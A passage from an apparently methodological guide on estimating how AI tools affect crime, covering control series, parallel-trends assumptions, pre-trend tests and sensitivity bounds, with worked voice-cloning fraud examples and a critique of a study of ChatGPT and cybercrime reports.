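- **Major roads in the same region.** The same police recorded the crashes, which deals with changes in data collection. But engineers treat major and minor roads differently.
- **The same minor roads in daytime.** Both the roads and the records are the same, and street lights are off during the day anyway.

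The lighting analysis used daytime casualties as its comparison. Without any control, it found a significant fall in night-time casualties after the lighting was cut, rather than the feared increase. But daytime casualties had also fallen, and there was no evidence of an additional change at night. Something other than lighting had apparently reduced casualties, or at least recorded casualties, both day and night.

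Lopez Bernal and colleagues then repeated the analysis with another region to see how a poor control would affect the result. They picked the region that most closely matched Birmingham and the Black Country in number of roads, population size, age and sex mix, and unemployment. Its earlier trend in casualties was also not significantly different. With this control, the fall in night-time casualties again looked like strong evidence that cutting the lights had made the roads safer.

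Before 2010, the other region was a good match on everything they checked, but they could not tell from this whether it would go through the same changes afterwards. Similarly, two countries with the same income, age profile and history of impostor fraud would make a bad comparison if only one started blocking spoofed phone numbers.

Differences at the start can also be harmless. Women have lower rates of cycling head injury than men, but a province with a higher share of women cyclists can still be a fair comparison if that share stays steady. If the share rises faster in the province with the helmet law, head injuries may fall there even if helmets have no effect. Lopez Bernal and colleagues therefore recommend checking the make-up of both groups throughout the study. They also warn that some groups may react more strongly to the same shock, which is one reason similarity at baseline still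 has some value.

Even daytime casualties are an imperfect control, because people with poor eyesight might stop driving on darker roads at night and drive by day instead, which would move some crashes into the comparison. To check for this, Lopez Bernal and colleagues suggest comparing the results from the daytime control with those from another region.

There is evidence that crime moves in this way. Tompson, Steinbach, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found in *Absence of street lighting may prevent vehicle crime* that thefts from vehicles fell in streets where the lights went off at midnight. In adjacent streets where the lighting had not changed, night-time thefts rose by 55% relative to daytime, with an uncertainty range of 14% to 111%. If thieves moved to the lit streets because they could see what they were stealing, using those streets as the comparison would count each displaced theft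 twice, once as a fall in the dark street and once as a rise in the lit one, and so overestimate how much theft darkness prevents.

Daytime is not a safe comparison for these thefts either. In streets with dimmed lights, night-time thefts fell relative to daytime thefts while thefts over the whole day rose, which suggests that some thieves had changed their hours. The evidence is limited because it comes from a single police force and the exact time of some offences was unknown, according to *Street lighting may help rather than hinder vehicle crime*, a summary from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. Still, because thieves can choose when to steal, the daytime control that seems to work for crashes may well fail for theft on the same streets.

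### Listing the shocks and reporting both results

Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend listing the likely shocks before choosing a control, then choosing one that those shocks would also affect. Researchers should also plan both an uncontrolled and a controlled analysis in advance and report the two with equal prominence. If several shocks are plausible, researchers may need several controls, which they should also specify in advance. Otherwise, a council that wanted to defend dimming its street lights could try every control and publish only the result that made the roads look safest.

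For impostor fraud, the list of other influences might include a recession, the blocking of spoofed numbers, a new reporting form and a publicity campaign by the banks. Doorstep fraud would share the recession but probably not the blocking. Fraud by text message might share the form and the campaign, but it would be more open to substitution. The list would make it fairly clear that neither type of fraud is enough as a comparison on its own.

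Lopez Bernal and colleagues are more confident that an effect is real when the controlled and uncontrolled analyses agree. If only the uncontrolled analysis finds an effect, an outside event may have changed both the outcome and control series. If only the controlled analysis finds one, something may have changed the control series alone.

Their advice about agreement needs a caveat, because agreement is reassuring only if the control would have picked up the shocks on the list. In their own street light example, the uncontrolled analysis agreed with the one that used another region as a control, and both were wrong.

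Estimates of the same effect can differ widely even with a good control. Bottomley and colleagues re-examined an infection-control programme in 130 health facilities for American veterans. The outcome was a type of bloodstream infection caught in hospital, and the control was the same type of infection caught outside. Projecting the past trend in hospital infections gave a reduction of 1.98 cases per 10,000 patient-days by the end of the study, while subtracting the control gave a reduction of only 0.81. Based on the past trend, infections would have kept rising without the programme, but based on the control, they would have fallen.

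Bottomley and colleagues found the control more convincing because the programme was unlikely to affect infections caught outside hospital, and the two series shared a population and a method of surveillance. But they noted that the share of outside infections treated without a hospital stay might have changed. If that share rose, fewer infections would have been recorded in the control, with no matching effect on hospital infections, and the estimate of 0.81 would understate the benefit. A reader who saw only one of the two estimates would not know that they differed.

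Many researchers add the control to a regression as an explanatory variable instead of subtracting it. Bottomley and colleagues advise against this because a control series contains random error as well as the shared trend. The error makes the regression underweight the control, which leaves some of the confounding in the estimate.

### Whether an uncontrolled series can support a causal claim

Sometimes a researcher has no suitable control. Benmarhnia and Rudolph, two critics of the 2018 paper, argued that an interrupted time series without a control is not a valid way to assess cause and effect. They also argued that researchers should not evaluate the intervention if no method with more credible assumptions is available. *Difference in difference, controlled interrupted time series and synthetic controls* is a reply by Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2019).

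The reply accepts that an uncontrolled series can't rule out the effects of other events at the time of the intervention, and says researchers should state this openly. But some laws and crises affect a whole country at once, and refusing to evaluate them would mean that the interventions that are hardest to evaluate are studied least. Lopez Bernal and colleagues argue that an interrupted time series is the strongest design available for these events, and that readers can judge its result by the size of the effect, whether the mechanism is plausible and whether other places had similar results.

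The two sides also disagreed about whether a controlled interrupted time series is the same method as difference-in-differences. Lopez Bernal and colleagues say the two differ because a controlled interrupted time series uses many points in time and can adjust for different trends. Bottomley and colleagues show that the two are the same calculation in the simplest case, where the trends are shared and the effect is constant.

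In a direct test, the uncontrolled design got the direction of an effect wrong. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, drawing 30,000 names from a waiting list of 90,000. Because chance decided who won, researchers could compare winners with losers, and they found that Medicaid substantially increased visits to emergency departments. In *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design*, Baicker and Svoronos (2019) analysed only the winners' visits, as an uncontrolled series, and found a large and statistically significant reduction. The corrections usually recommended for the method did not fix the error.

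Some evidence also supports the design. Baicker and Svoronos describe work by Fretheim and colleagues, who reanalysed randomised trials of nine interventions in health facilities, such as computer-based decision support. The interrupted time series largely agreed with the trial in eight of them, and adding a comparison group resolved the disagreement in the ninth. Results counted as agreeing if their confidence intervals overlapped, which is a rather lenient test because wide intervals overlap easily. Baicker and Svoronos also suggest that changes within a health facility may be less exposed to outside events than changes that affect a whole population, which are harder to keep track of.

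The release of an AI model is much more like the second kind of change. Relying on a single series is also risky when the harm was already following an unusual pattern, since that is often why somebody decided to study it. Baicker and Svoronos give the example of people who join job-training schemes. Their earnings tend to drop just before they enrol, because many have recently lost their jobs. Extending that drop into the future makes any later recovery look like an effect of the scheme. With fraud, the error could go the other way. If impostor fraud had surged briefly before voice cloning arrived, extending the surge would predict too many cases and hide some of the harm.

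Benmarhnia and Rudolph's rule still seems too strict. If impostor fraud had been flat for ten years and then tripled within a month of a release, with no change in reporting, it would be odd to draw no conclusion. But few AI harms rise that sharply. Gradual rises are more common, and an uncontrolled series is weak evidence of what caused them.

A researcher who has no unaffected group may still be able to use another outcome as a control. When Lopez Bernal and colleagues studied the effect of the financial crisis on suicides in Spain, they used accidental deaths as a control outcome. Courts review both kinds of death, and officials record them in similar ways, so a change in those procedures would have affected both counts. If a chatbot is released everywhere on the same day, there may be no unaffected country, but there can still be crimes that it does little to help, which could serve as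 the control.

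## The parallel-trends assumption

Doorstep fraud can serve as the control for impostor fraud only if parallel trends holds. Roth and colleagues write this assumption as

E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 1] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 0].

E stands for an average, and Y₁(0) and Y₂(0) are the outcomes without the capability, before and after its start date. D is 1 for the target and 0 for the comparison. The left side is the change in impostor fraud that would have happened without voice cloning, and the right side is the corresponding change in doorstep fraud.

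If voice cloning had no effect on doorstep fraud, the police files show the whole right side of the equation but only half of the left. They show Y₁(0) for impostor fraud as long as nobody was cloning voices in the year before, a condition economists call "no anticipation". They can't show Y₂(0) for impostor fraud, so we have to infer it by assuming parallel trends.

The two crimes can differ greatly as long as the gap between them would have stayed constant without the capability, as in the equations of Bottomley and colleagues. In *Causal progress with imperfect placebo treatments and outcomes*, Rohde and Hazlett (2024) express this in terms of confounding, which must distort the gap between the series by the same amount before and after the start date. A negative control outcome, which the confounders can affect but the capability cannot, provides a further check on this assumption.

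Past data can make the assumption plausible but can't prove it, because the assumption concerns what would have happened after the start date without the capability. Roth and colleagues repeat an example from the economists Kahn-Lang and Lang. The average heights of boys and girls rise in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge. Jewish boys have their bar mitzvah at 13, so a comparison with girls that relied on the earlier parallel trend would wrongly conclude that the ceremony makes boys taller. Similarly, impostor fraud and doorstep fraud could move together for ten years and then diverge because phone companies began blocking spoofed numbers in the month the cloning software came out.

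Some researchers assume parallel trends both before and after the start date, so a divergence before that date directly contradicts their assumption. If researchers assume parallel trends only after the start date, the same divergence is at best indirect evidence against the assumption, as *The role of parallel trends in event study settings* (2020) points out.

### Counts or percentages

The two estimates of the effect of voice cloning, 340 from counts and 300 from percentages, depend on different versions of the assumption, which can't both be true. The estimates would agree only if the two crimes had started at the same level or doorstep fraud had not changed.

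Researchers usually compare percentage changes by taking natural logarithms. The logarithm of impostor fraud rose by 0.405 and that of doorstep fraud by 0.182, so the estimated effect is 0.223 log points. Since e^0.223 is 1.25, impostor fraud was 25% higher than expected, which again gives 300 extra reports.

Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, show that for parallel trends to hold on every scale, the whole distribution of untreated outcomes, not just the average, has to change in the same way in both groups. In practice, that happens if treatment was assigned by chance, if neither group's outcomes would have changed over time without the treatment, or if the population is a mixture of people who were treated by chance and people whose outcomes would not have changed.

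They illustrate the mixture with earnings. Half the workers are young, and their earnings grow over time but are the same in the treated and comparison groups. The other half are older, and their earnings differ between the groups but never change. Average untreated earnings then rise by 10.47 in both groups, from 22.65 in one and 51.10 in the other, and the average logarithm of earnings rises by 0.50 in both.

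Impostor fraud and doorstep fraud don't fit any of these cases, because the crime that voice cloning would help wasn't chosen at random and doorstep fraud changed over time. A researcher therefore has to argue for one scale.

Sometimes the data show that the choice of scale must matter. Roth and Sant'Anna studied American states that raised their minimum wage between 2007 and 2015. They added the change in the comparison states' wage distribution to the starting distribution in the states that raised it. The result was a negative share of people earning roughly $5 to $7 an hour, which is impossible, so parallel trends must have failed on at least one scale. Starting from 2010 instead produced no clear contradiction, but the choice of scale could still have mattered.

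For counts of different crimes, logarithms or ratios are usually the better choice, because most shocks change each count roughly in proportion to its size. Suppose the comparison is shoplifting, which rises by 5%, from 10,000 reports a month to 10,500, while impostor fraud rises from 1,000 to 1,500. Both rise by 500 reports, so comparing the changes in counts would give an estimated effect of zero for voice cloning. If impostor fraud would also have risen by 5% without voice cloning, it would have reached 1,050, which leaves 450 extra reports.

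Comparing logarithms is unsuitable when a change adds the same number of reports to each crime rather than the same percentage, as when the police hire a clerk who can process another 100 reports of each crime a month. Logarithms also fail when a small town has a month with no reports, since zero has no logarithm. A Poisson regression models the logarithm of the expected count, so it can handle zeros while keeping the comparison in percentages.

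### Looking for an earlier divergence

Suppose the police also have figures for two earlier years. The bottom row of the table shows the gap between the logarithms of the figures for the two crimes, compared with the gap in the year before voice cloning.

| | Three years before | Two years before | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor fraud, reports a month | 760 | 880 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
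| Doorstep fraud, reports a month | 620 | 740 | 800 | 960 |
| Gap in logs, relative to year before | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0 | +0.22 |

An event-study plot is a graph of that bottom row, with a confidence interval around each point. If T is the target, C the comparison and 0 the year before the capability, the point for year s is

βₛ = (ln Tₛ − ln T₀) − (ln Cₛ − ln C₀).

The value for the year before the start date is zero by construction. If the trends were parallel, the earlier points should also be close to zero, and an effect should appear as a break after the start date. Here the gap widened by 0.05 in the last year before voice cloning, which is small compared with the later increase of 0.22.

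The same table shows why earlier data rarely settle the choice of scale. Between the first two years, reports of each crime rose by 120, so the trends were parallel in counts but not in logs. In the following year, reports of impostor fraud rose by twice as much as reports of doorstep fraud, so the trends weren't parallel on either scale.

Researchers commonly test whether any earlier point differs significantly from zero, and proceed if none does. *Nothing to See Here?* (Bilinski and Hatfield, 2018, since revised) reviewed all 51 difference-in-differences papers that two leading American medical journals published from 2018 to 2022. In 27, the researchers plotted the series and judged by eye that they were parallel. In 18, they tested for a difference in slope and took a non-significant result to mean that there was none.

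A longer record helps if the extra years are relevant. A post on the World Bank's *Development Impact* blog argues for having ten extra periods of earlier data, partly because the series then have more periods in which they could diverge. But data on impostor fraud from before most people had mobile phones would be little help in predicting how phone fraud was about to change.

### Why passing the test is weak evidence

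The test can miss a divergence large enough to matter. Suppose the plot has one earlier point, with a standard error of 0.05. The test then detects a gap only if the estimate is larger than 0.098. If impostor fraud is diverging from doorstep fraud by 0.098 a year, for reasons unrelated to voice cloning, the test will miss this about half the time. The divergence alone would create a false effect of 0.098 in the first year, more than two-fifths of the 0.223 in the example. By the third year, the false effect would reach 0.294.

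Roth (2022), in *Pre-test with Caution*, checked how much bias the usual test for earlier divergence could miss in published work. He found 70 papers with event-study plots in three leading economics journals between 2014 and mid-2018, and could analyse 12. None of the 12 discussed how large an earlier divergence its data could rule out. For each paper, he calculated the steady divergence that the test would detect only half the time, and how much it would bias the result. In the worst case, the bias was larger than the paper's estimated effect, and a 95% confidence interval would have contained the true effect only 24% of the time.

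Keeping only the studies that pass can make the bias worse. Every point on the plot shows the difference from the same reference year. Suppose impostor fraud is drifting upwards but is, by chance, unusually low in that year. The earlier years then look closer to the reference year than they should, which helps the study pass, and the later rise is measured from a lower base, which makes the effect look larger. With the drift of 0.098, and equally noisy points before and after, the average false effect among studies that pass is about 0.118.

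In the 12 papers Roth examined, selection added up to 103% to the bias in the first period after the start date and up to 48% to the average bias over all periods after that date, assuming a divergence that tests detect half the time. In a few of the papers, selection reduced the bias. The calculations cover only straight-line divergences. The 12 papers are also not a random sample of attempted studies, because papers with an obvious earlier divergence may never have reached these journals.

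Journals still have reason to consider earlier trends. Roth shows that requiring a non-significant result on a test of those trends can lower the average bias in published work, because it screens out some of the worst comparisons. The requirement helps least when nearly all attempted studies have a bad comparison or when the test has little power to tell good ones from bad.

Statisticians have found partial remedies for the selection problem. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) gives a test that uses only observations from before treatment and avoids the extra bias if the errors are independent and have equal variance. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) derives confidence intervals that remain valid after a study passes a test for parallel trends. These intervals require an explicit assumption about how the divergence after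 treatment relates to the divergence before it, which passing a test seems to make unnecessary.

### Making the study prove that the divergence is small

Bilinski and Hatfield propose an equivalence test, in which the null hypothesis is that the trends diverge by a large amount and a study passes only if the data rule that out. The usual test takes parallel trends as the null hypothesis and looks for evidence against it.

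To say what counts as large, they fit two models, one that assumes parallel trends and one that lets the target have its own linear trend. If β is the effect in the first model, βₑ the effect in the second and c the largest difference the researcher could tolerate, the hypotheses are

H₀: |β − βₑ| ≥ c, against H₁: |β − βₑ| < c.

This puts the threshold on the same scale as the effect, where it is easier to judge. In the simplest case, the difference between the two estimates equals the difference in slope times T/2, where T is the number of periods in the whole study. With 24 months of data, a slope difference of 0.005 log points a month changes the estimate by 0.06 log points, even though it looks negligible on a graph.

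Noisy data make the ordinary test easier to pass and the equivalence test harder. Suppose the researcher will tolerate a difference of 0.05 and the standard error of that difference is also 0.05. Even if the observed difference is exactly zero, the study would fail an equivalence test at the usual 5% level, because a true difference of 0.05 remains quite compatible with the data. It would easily pass the ordinary test. Small police forces with erratic monthly counts would often fail an equivalence test, and they should, because their data are often too noisy to rule out a difference larger than the researcher will tolerate.

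Roth and colleagues consider this an improvement, but they object that it doesn't guarantee a valid confidence interval for the effect and doesn't give researchers clear guidance when a study fails. They also warn that selecting studies by their results can still distort the estimates. The first two objections still stand, but Bilinski and Hatfield partly answer the third in their revised version, which shows that their procedure adds no bias under several common assumptions about the errors, such as independence.

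### Adjusting for covariates and trends

Trends that are not parallel overall may still be parallel among similar people. Suppose the country is ageing and older people are the main victims of doorstep fraud, while impostors call people of all ages. Ageing would then raise doorstep fraud faster than impostor fraud. A researcher could compare the two crimes separately among victims under and over 70, then average the results, weighting each group by its share of impostor fraud.

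The covariate must be something that the capability can't change. If voice cloning makes people install call-blocking apps, comparing only people who use such apps equally can introduce bias. Matching on past values of the outcome, as synthetic controls also do, carries a different risk. A doorstep-fraud series may match the target only because of an unusual spike, and when the spike fades, the series falls for reasons unrelated to the target.

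Another common adjustment gives each series its own linear trend. It works if the gap between the series would have kept widening at a constant rate. If the effect builds up gradually, though, the trend can absorb it. Suppose the gap between impostor and doorstep fraud is flat for twelve months, and then voice cloning raises it by 0.02 log points a month for the next twelve. The average effect over the second year is 0.13, but a regression with one linear trend for all 24 months and a single jump at the start date estimates the trend at 0.01 a month and the jump at only 0.01.

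Bilinski and Hatfield's model avoids this by giving each later period its own coefficient, so only the earlier data determine the trend. In the example, the trend would be zero and the average effect would be 0.13, which is correct.

But extending a trend from earlier data can also create a false effect. Suppose a bank campaign reduced impostor fraud relative to doorstep fraud by 0.01 log points a month for a year, and then the gap stopped changing. Suppose also that voice cloning arrived just then but had no effect on fraud. Extending the old trend predicts a further fall, so a researcher would wrongly estimate that voice cloning raised impostor fraud by an average of 0.065 log points, or about 7%, over the next year. AI uptake is often gradual, so a researcher should show the estimate with and without the trend and explain why the trend would have continued in a straight line.

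### How large a violation the result can survive

Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, don't ask for a verdict on whether the trends were parallel. They ask how far from parallel the trends would have to be to overturn the result. Let δₜ be the change in the gap, since the reference year, that would have occurred by year t without the capability. Parallel trends requires δ to be zero after the start date. Rambachan and Roth allow it to vary within a limit:

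|δₜ₊₁ − δₜ| ≤ M × (largest earlier change in the gap from one year to the next).

Setting M to 0 is the same as assuming parallel trends. Setting it to 1 allows the gap to change in a later year by as much as its largest change in any earlier year. Rambachan and Roth took this idea from Manski and Pepper's work on laws that let people carry guns.

In the fraud example, the gap changed by 0.03 in one earlier year and by 0.05 in the next, so the largest earlier divergence is 0.05. The results for the first year after voice cloning are:

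| M | Largest later divergence | Range for the effect, in log points | Extra reports a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.223 | 300 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.173 to 0.273 | about 240 to 360 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.123 to 0.323 | about 175 to 415 |
| 4.5 | about 0.223 | 0 to 0.446 | 0 to 540 |

The effect could be zero only if the later divergence were about 4.5 times the largest earlier one. Researchers call this multiple the breakdown value, and Roth and colleagues recommend reporting it routinely. The limit applies to each year's change, so the possible error grows over time. If each year's divergence is no larger than the largest earlier one (M = 1), the error could reach 0.05 in the first year, 0.10 in the second and 0.15 in the third.

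These ranges leave out sampling error. Rambachan and Roth's confidence intervals account for it, both in the effect and in the earlier divergences. Noisy earlier data therefore tend to widen the interval, whereas they make a study more likely to pass the ordinary test.

A breakdown value of 4.5 is less reassuring than it sounds because it depends on how calm the earlier years were. If the new online form accounts for 100 of the 1,500 reports, it adds 0.069 log points, more than any earlier divergence, and the true effect is 0.154, which is outside the range for M = 1. The researcher couldn't have foreseen this from the earlier years because the form didn't exist then. Roth and colleagues make the same point about a treatment that coincides with an unusually deep recession.

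Knowing which way a confounder biases the estimate can narrow the range. If the only plausible confounder were the blocking of spoofed numbers, which reduces impostor fraud, the true effect would be at least 0.223, and with M at 1 it would lie between 0.223 and 0.273.

Rambachan and Roth also offer a limit for slow-moving confounders, such as an ageing population. It restricts how much the slope of the gap can change from one year to the next. Allowing no change means extending a straight line, as *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) notes. That doesn't fit the fraud figures, where the gap narrowed by 0.03 in one year and widened by 0.05 in the next, a change in slope of 0.08. Allowing another change of that size gives an effect between about 0.09 and 0.25. This is still positive, but the lower end is about half of what the other limit gave with M at 1.

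Two recent papers relax these limits further. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) lets researchers give some earlier periods more weight than others, which could be useful if one of them fell during a pandemic. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (Fenaroli, 2026) derives bounds that also allow for effects before the official start date. These bounds suit a capability like voice cloning, which a few offenders may have used before it became cheap.

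Roth and colleagues describe another way to set bounds, which uses one comparison series that would have grown faster than the target and a second that would have grown more slowly. If doorstep fraud, up 20%, and burglary, up 5%, were such a pair, impostor fraud would have reached between 1,050 and 1,200 reports without voice cloning, so the effect would be between 300 and 450 reports. The researcher has to argue that the target's growth would have fallen between the two, since nobody can check it.

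### When exposure is a matter of degree

So far the comparison has been a series that the capability didn't affect. When a tool is available everywhere, there may be no such series, only places or people with more or less exposure to it. Economists faced the same problem when the US federal minimum wage rose in the early 1990s. The increase applied in every state, so David Card compared states by the share of teenagers who had been earning less than the new minimum.

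Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, show that such comparisons need a stronger assumption. Ordinary parallel trends is enough to compare a highly exposed town with an unexposed one, because it says what would have happened to both without the capability. To compare high exposure with low exposure, a researcher also needs to know what would have happened to the highly exposed town at the lower level. Callaway and colleagues call the extra assumption "strong" parallel trends:

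E[Yₜ(d) − Yₜ₋₁(0)] = E[Yₜ(d) − Yₜ₋₁(0) | D = d], for every level of exposure d.

Yₜ(d) is the outcome at exposure d. The left side is what the average change would have been if every town had exposure d, and the right side is the average change in the towns that had it. The assumption therefore requires the towns at each level of exposure to have changed, on average, as all the towns would have at that level.

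Suppose impostor fraud would have stayed flat in every town without voice cloning. With voice cloning, it rises by 30% in towns where many residents have recordings of their voice online, and by 10% in towns where few do. The difference of 20 percentage points could overstate the effect of having more recordings, because the highly exposed towns may also have more people who live alone, with nobody nearby to ask whether a call is genuine. If fraud in those towns would have risen by 18% with only a few recordings online, the additional recordings account for only 12 of the 20 points, and the other 8 come from differences between the towns.

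Earlier trends can't reveal this error because it comes from how these towns respond to voice cloning. Fraud was flat everywhere before voice cloning, so these towns would pass any test for an earlier divergence.

Even under strong parallel trends, the 20 points measure the effect of higher exposure compared with lower exposure, not the whole harm from voice cloning. The whole harm in the highly exposed towns was 30%, and estimating it requires either a town with no exposure or an assumption about what happens as exposure falls to zero.

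Researchers often summarise the effect of exposure at all levels with one regression slope, but Callaway and colleagues show that this slope typically gives the most weight to levels near the average. If a voice cloner needs several minutes of clear speech to make a convincing fake, exposure has no effect until it reaches that point, after which the effect may be large. A single slope would hide this threshold, so it is better to estimate the effect separately at several levels of exposure.

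## Other crime types as the comparison

When a tool becomes available in every town at once, the only unexposed comparison may be a crime that the tool doesn't help people commit. In *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, Luu and Samuel (2025) looked for ChatGPT's effect on recorded cybercrime without such a comparison, using two databases. AbuseIPDB collects reports of IP addresses that send attacks or spam, and many of these reports come from system administrators and their security software. Chainabuse collects the public's reports of cryptocurrency scams.

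They fitted the usual interrupted time series model to the weekly counts in each database, allowing both a jump and a change of slope at ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Malicious addresses (AbuseIPDB) | Crypto scams (Chainabuse) |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2022 to October 2023 | January 2021 to October 2023 |
| Total reports | 464,190,074 | 281,115 |
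| Weekly trend before release (β₁) | +14,110 | +4.2 |
| Jump at release (β₂) | +1,120,000 (625,000 to 1,610,000) | +722 (416 to 1,028) |
| Change in weekly trend (β₃) | −16,670 (−35,300 to 1,961) | +10.2 (0.3 to 20.1) |

The earlier trends predicted about 4.6 million address reports and 950 scam reports a week at the end of November 2022, so both jumps are large, at about 24% and 76%.

After the initial jump of 1.12 million address reports a week, the model subtracts another 16,670 every week. By the end of October 2023, the gap between the fitted line and the old trend had shrunk to about 330,000 a week, less than a third of the original jump. Luu and Samuel call the decline trivial because 16,670 is tiny next to 1.12 million, which overlooks how it accumulates. They suggest that people had become more aware of scams and that defences had improved. A burst of attacks from one large network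 of hijacked computers, which then slowly shrank, would produce the same pattern. The decline is also uncertain, since its interval includes zero.

As a check, they used a model in which each week's count can depend on the previous week's, and they added the price of Bitcoin to the model for scams. The estimated jump in scams stayed at about 700 a week, but its interval widened to between 58 and 1,342, and the change in trend was no longer distinguishable from zero.

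There is also something odd about the scam counts. In an ordinary regression with a constant term, the fitted values add up to the same total as the data. Here they add up to about 164,000, far short of 281,115, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. (The same sum for the address reports comes out within 2%.)

Luu and Samuel note that a control series could help rule out other explanations, but they don't add one, so those explanations remain possible. They advise caution about inferring causation.

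### FTX, new reporters and a merger

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, nineteen days before ChatGPT's release. With weekly data this noisy, it is hard to separate the effects of the two events. FTX's collapse could have raised scam reports in two ways. Frightened investors may have checked their other holdings and discovered frauds, and criminals may have offered to recover the money that FTX's customers had lost. *Sorting Out the Bad Seeds* (Gomez, van Liebergen and colleagues, 2024) classified 2,319 cryptocurrency reports made to the Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer organisation, and found that recovery scams had the highest median loss, at $1,700 per report. Adding Bitcoin's price to the regression doesn't solve the problem, because it assumes that scam reports respond to the price in the same way during a panic as in any other week.

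A researcher could separate the effect of FTX's collapse from that of ChatGPT by looking at thefts by "clipper" malware, which replaces a cryptocurrency address the victim has copied with the thief's. These thefts involve no persuasion, so fluent writing adds little to them, but a panic should lead more people to check their accounts and report thefts. If reports of clipper thefts also jumped by three-quarters, the panic would be a more likely cause than ChatGPT. The researcher would have to exclude recovery scams from the outcome being studied, because FTX's collapse could increase those scams without increasing clipper thefts.

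FTX is an unlikely cause of the jump in malicious addresses, and a change in who reports them is more plausible. Companies can connect their security systems to AbuseIPDB, so one large new user can suddenly add many automatic reports. Automated password guessing would be a good control outcome, since bots were doing it on a huge scale long before ChatGPT. If reports of password guessing also rose by a quarter in December 2022, the database had probably gained reporters. Another check would be to count only reports from users who were active throughout.

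The history of the websites is a serious problem for the scam reports. Chainabuse launched in 2022, according to crypto.news' *TRM Labs acquires Chainabuse*, but the series begins in January 2021, and Luu and Samuel don't say where the earlier reports came from. Gomez and colleagues mention that a rival site, BitcoinAbuse, began redirecting its users to Chainabuse in early June 2023. On 11 October 2023, the day after the study's data end, TRM Labs (2023), the company behind Chainabuse, announced that it had bought BitcoinAbuse and combined all the earlier reports in one platform.

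The redirection came too late to cause a jump in November 2022, but it could explain the steeper trend. Suppose it brought Chainabuse 320 extra reports a week from June. Fitting one straight line to the whole period after the release would turn that late rise into an upward slope of about 10 reports a week, enough to account for all of β₃. The fit would also underestimate the jump at the release by about 100 reports.

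Victims may also have changed sites before the redirection. The yearly figures from Gomez and colleagues imply that BitcoinAbuse received about 1,290 reports a week in 2022 and about 635 a week from January to early June 2023. The fall of about 655 a week is close to the 722 that Chainabuse gained. Unless the Chainabuse counts already include reports made to BitcoinAbuse, much of the jump in scams may have come from victims switching websites.

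Comparing currencies can test whether reporting moved from BitcoinAbuse to Chainabuse, because BitcoinAbuse accepted only Bitcoin addresses. Such a move should raise Chainabuse's reports about Bitcoin but not those about other currencies, whereas scammers with a chatbot have no obvious reason to prefer Bitcoin. Adding the two sites' reports together for the whole period would also help, although BitcoinAbuse did not check its reports, while Chainabuse staff review each one and remove spam, according to TRM Labs' *Verifying the accuracy of reported information*.

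The labels on BitcoinAbuse can also mislead. Gomez and colleagues found that most of the reports users had filed under "ransomware" were spam. A researcher could reasonably have chosen ransomware as the control outcome because chatbots do little for it, but would have been measuring mostly spam.

### When the total stays flat

Luu and Samuel's address reports cover everything from scraping web pages to ransomware. A total this broad can stay flat while AI changes its makeup. Kahn (2023), in *ChatGPT lets scammers craft emails that are so convincing*, reports a similar pattern at Darktrace, a British security company. The number of attempted attacks on Darktrace's customers barely changed in the month after ChatGPT reached a million users in early December 2022. Over the same period, the share of phishing emails with malicious links fell from 22% to 14%, and the emails' average linguistic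 complexity rose by 17%. Darktrace's working theory was that criminals were using ChatGPT to write emails persuasive enough to work without malware.

This is weak evidence about ChatGPT because it covers one company's customers for one month and has no comparison. But it fits poorly with a 24% jump in malicious activity at the same time, even allowing for differences in what Darktrace and AbuseIPDB count.

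The result also depends on which emails a study counts. Suppose Darktrace's customers received 1,000 phishing emails before ChatGPT and 1,000 after. Emails with links would have fallen from 220 to 140, and emails without them would have risen from 780 to 860. A study of all phishing would find no change, while a study of phishing without links would find a 10% rise.

Emails with links are a bad control for emails without them, even though both come from the same criminals and pass through the same filters. Emails with links fell by 36%, so using them as the control assumes that emails without links would have fallen by the same percentage, to about 496, if not for ChatGPT. The estimated effect would then be 364 extra emails, or 73%, when the actual rise was 80. Emails with links fell because criminals had changed tactics, and subtracting that fall counts the change in tactics twice.

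A target category has to be narrow enough to separate the crimes that AI helps with from those it doesn't, but a control from the same group of crimes may be useless. Adding the categories back together at the end is also useful, because a rise in one category may reflect a change of tactics rather than more crime. If the categories are very narrow, monthly counts become small and police officers disagree about where a case belongs.

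### Which crimes AI has reached

To choose the categories, researchers need evidence of what criminals do with AI, which police files rarely contain. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for it on cybercrime forums. They searched a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts for discussions of AI and found 97,895 relevant threads from November 2022 to December 2025. They analysed about 3,200 of these closely and later extended the search to July 2026.

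AI had caught on mainly where crime was already automated, such as junk websites that earn money from search traffic, social media bots and some romance scams. Hughes and colleagues found hardly any sign that it had changed ransomware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) or denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it fails. People who commit these crimes already relied on ready-made scripts, so few of them needed help with coding. From January 2026, many forum users started using Claude for coding, but overwhelmingly for generic programming.

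On this evidence, denial-of-service attacks are a plausible control outcome for a study of chatbots and phishing, at least up to mid-2026. A change in how many companies share their security logs would affect the recorded counts of both crimes, so the comparison would help account for it. The comparison would not account for a new spam filter, which would affect only phishing, or for a police raid on the services that rent out denial-of-service attacks, which would reduce those attacks without affecting phishing.

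The forums had few threads on cloned voices and text-to-speech, and the number stayed steady over time. One user who sold intimate content under a false identity described answering customers in a cloned voice, which helped them trust the seller. But Hughes and colleagues saw no real discussion of successful voice fraud against businesses.

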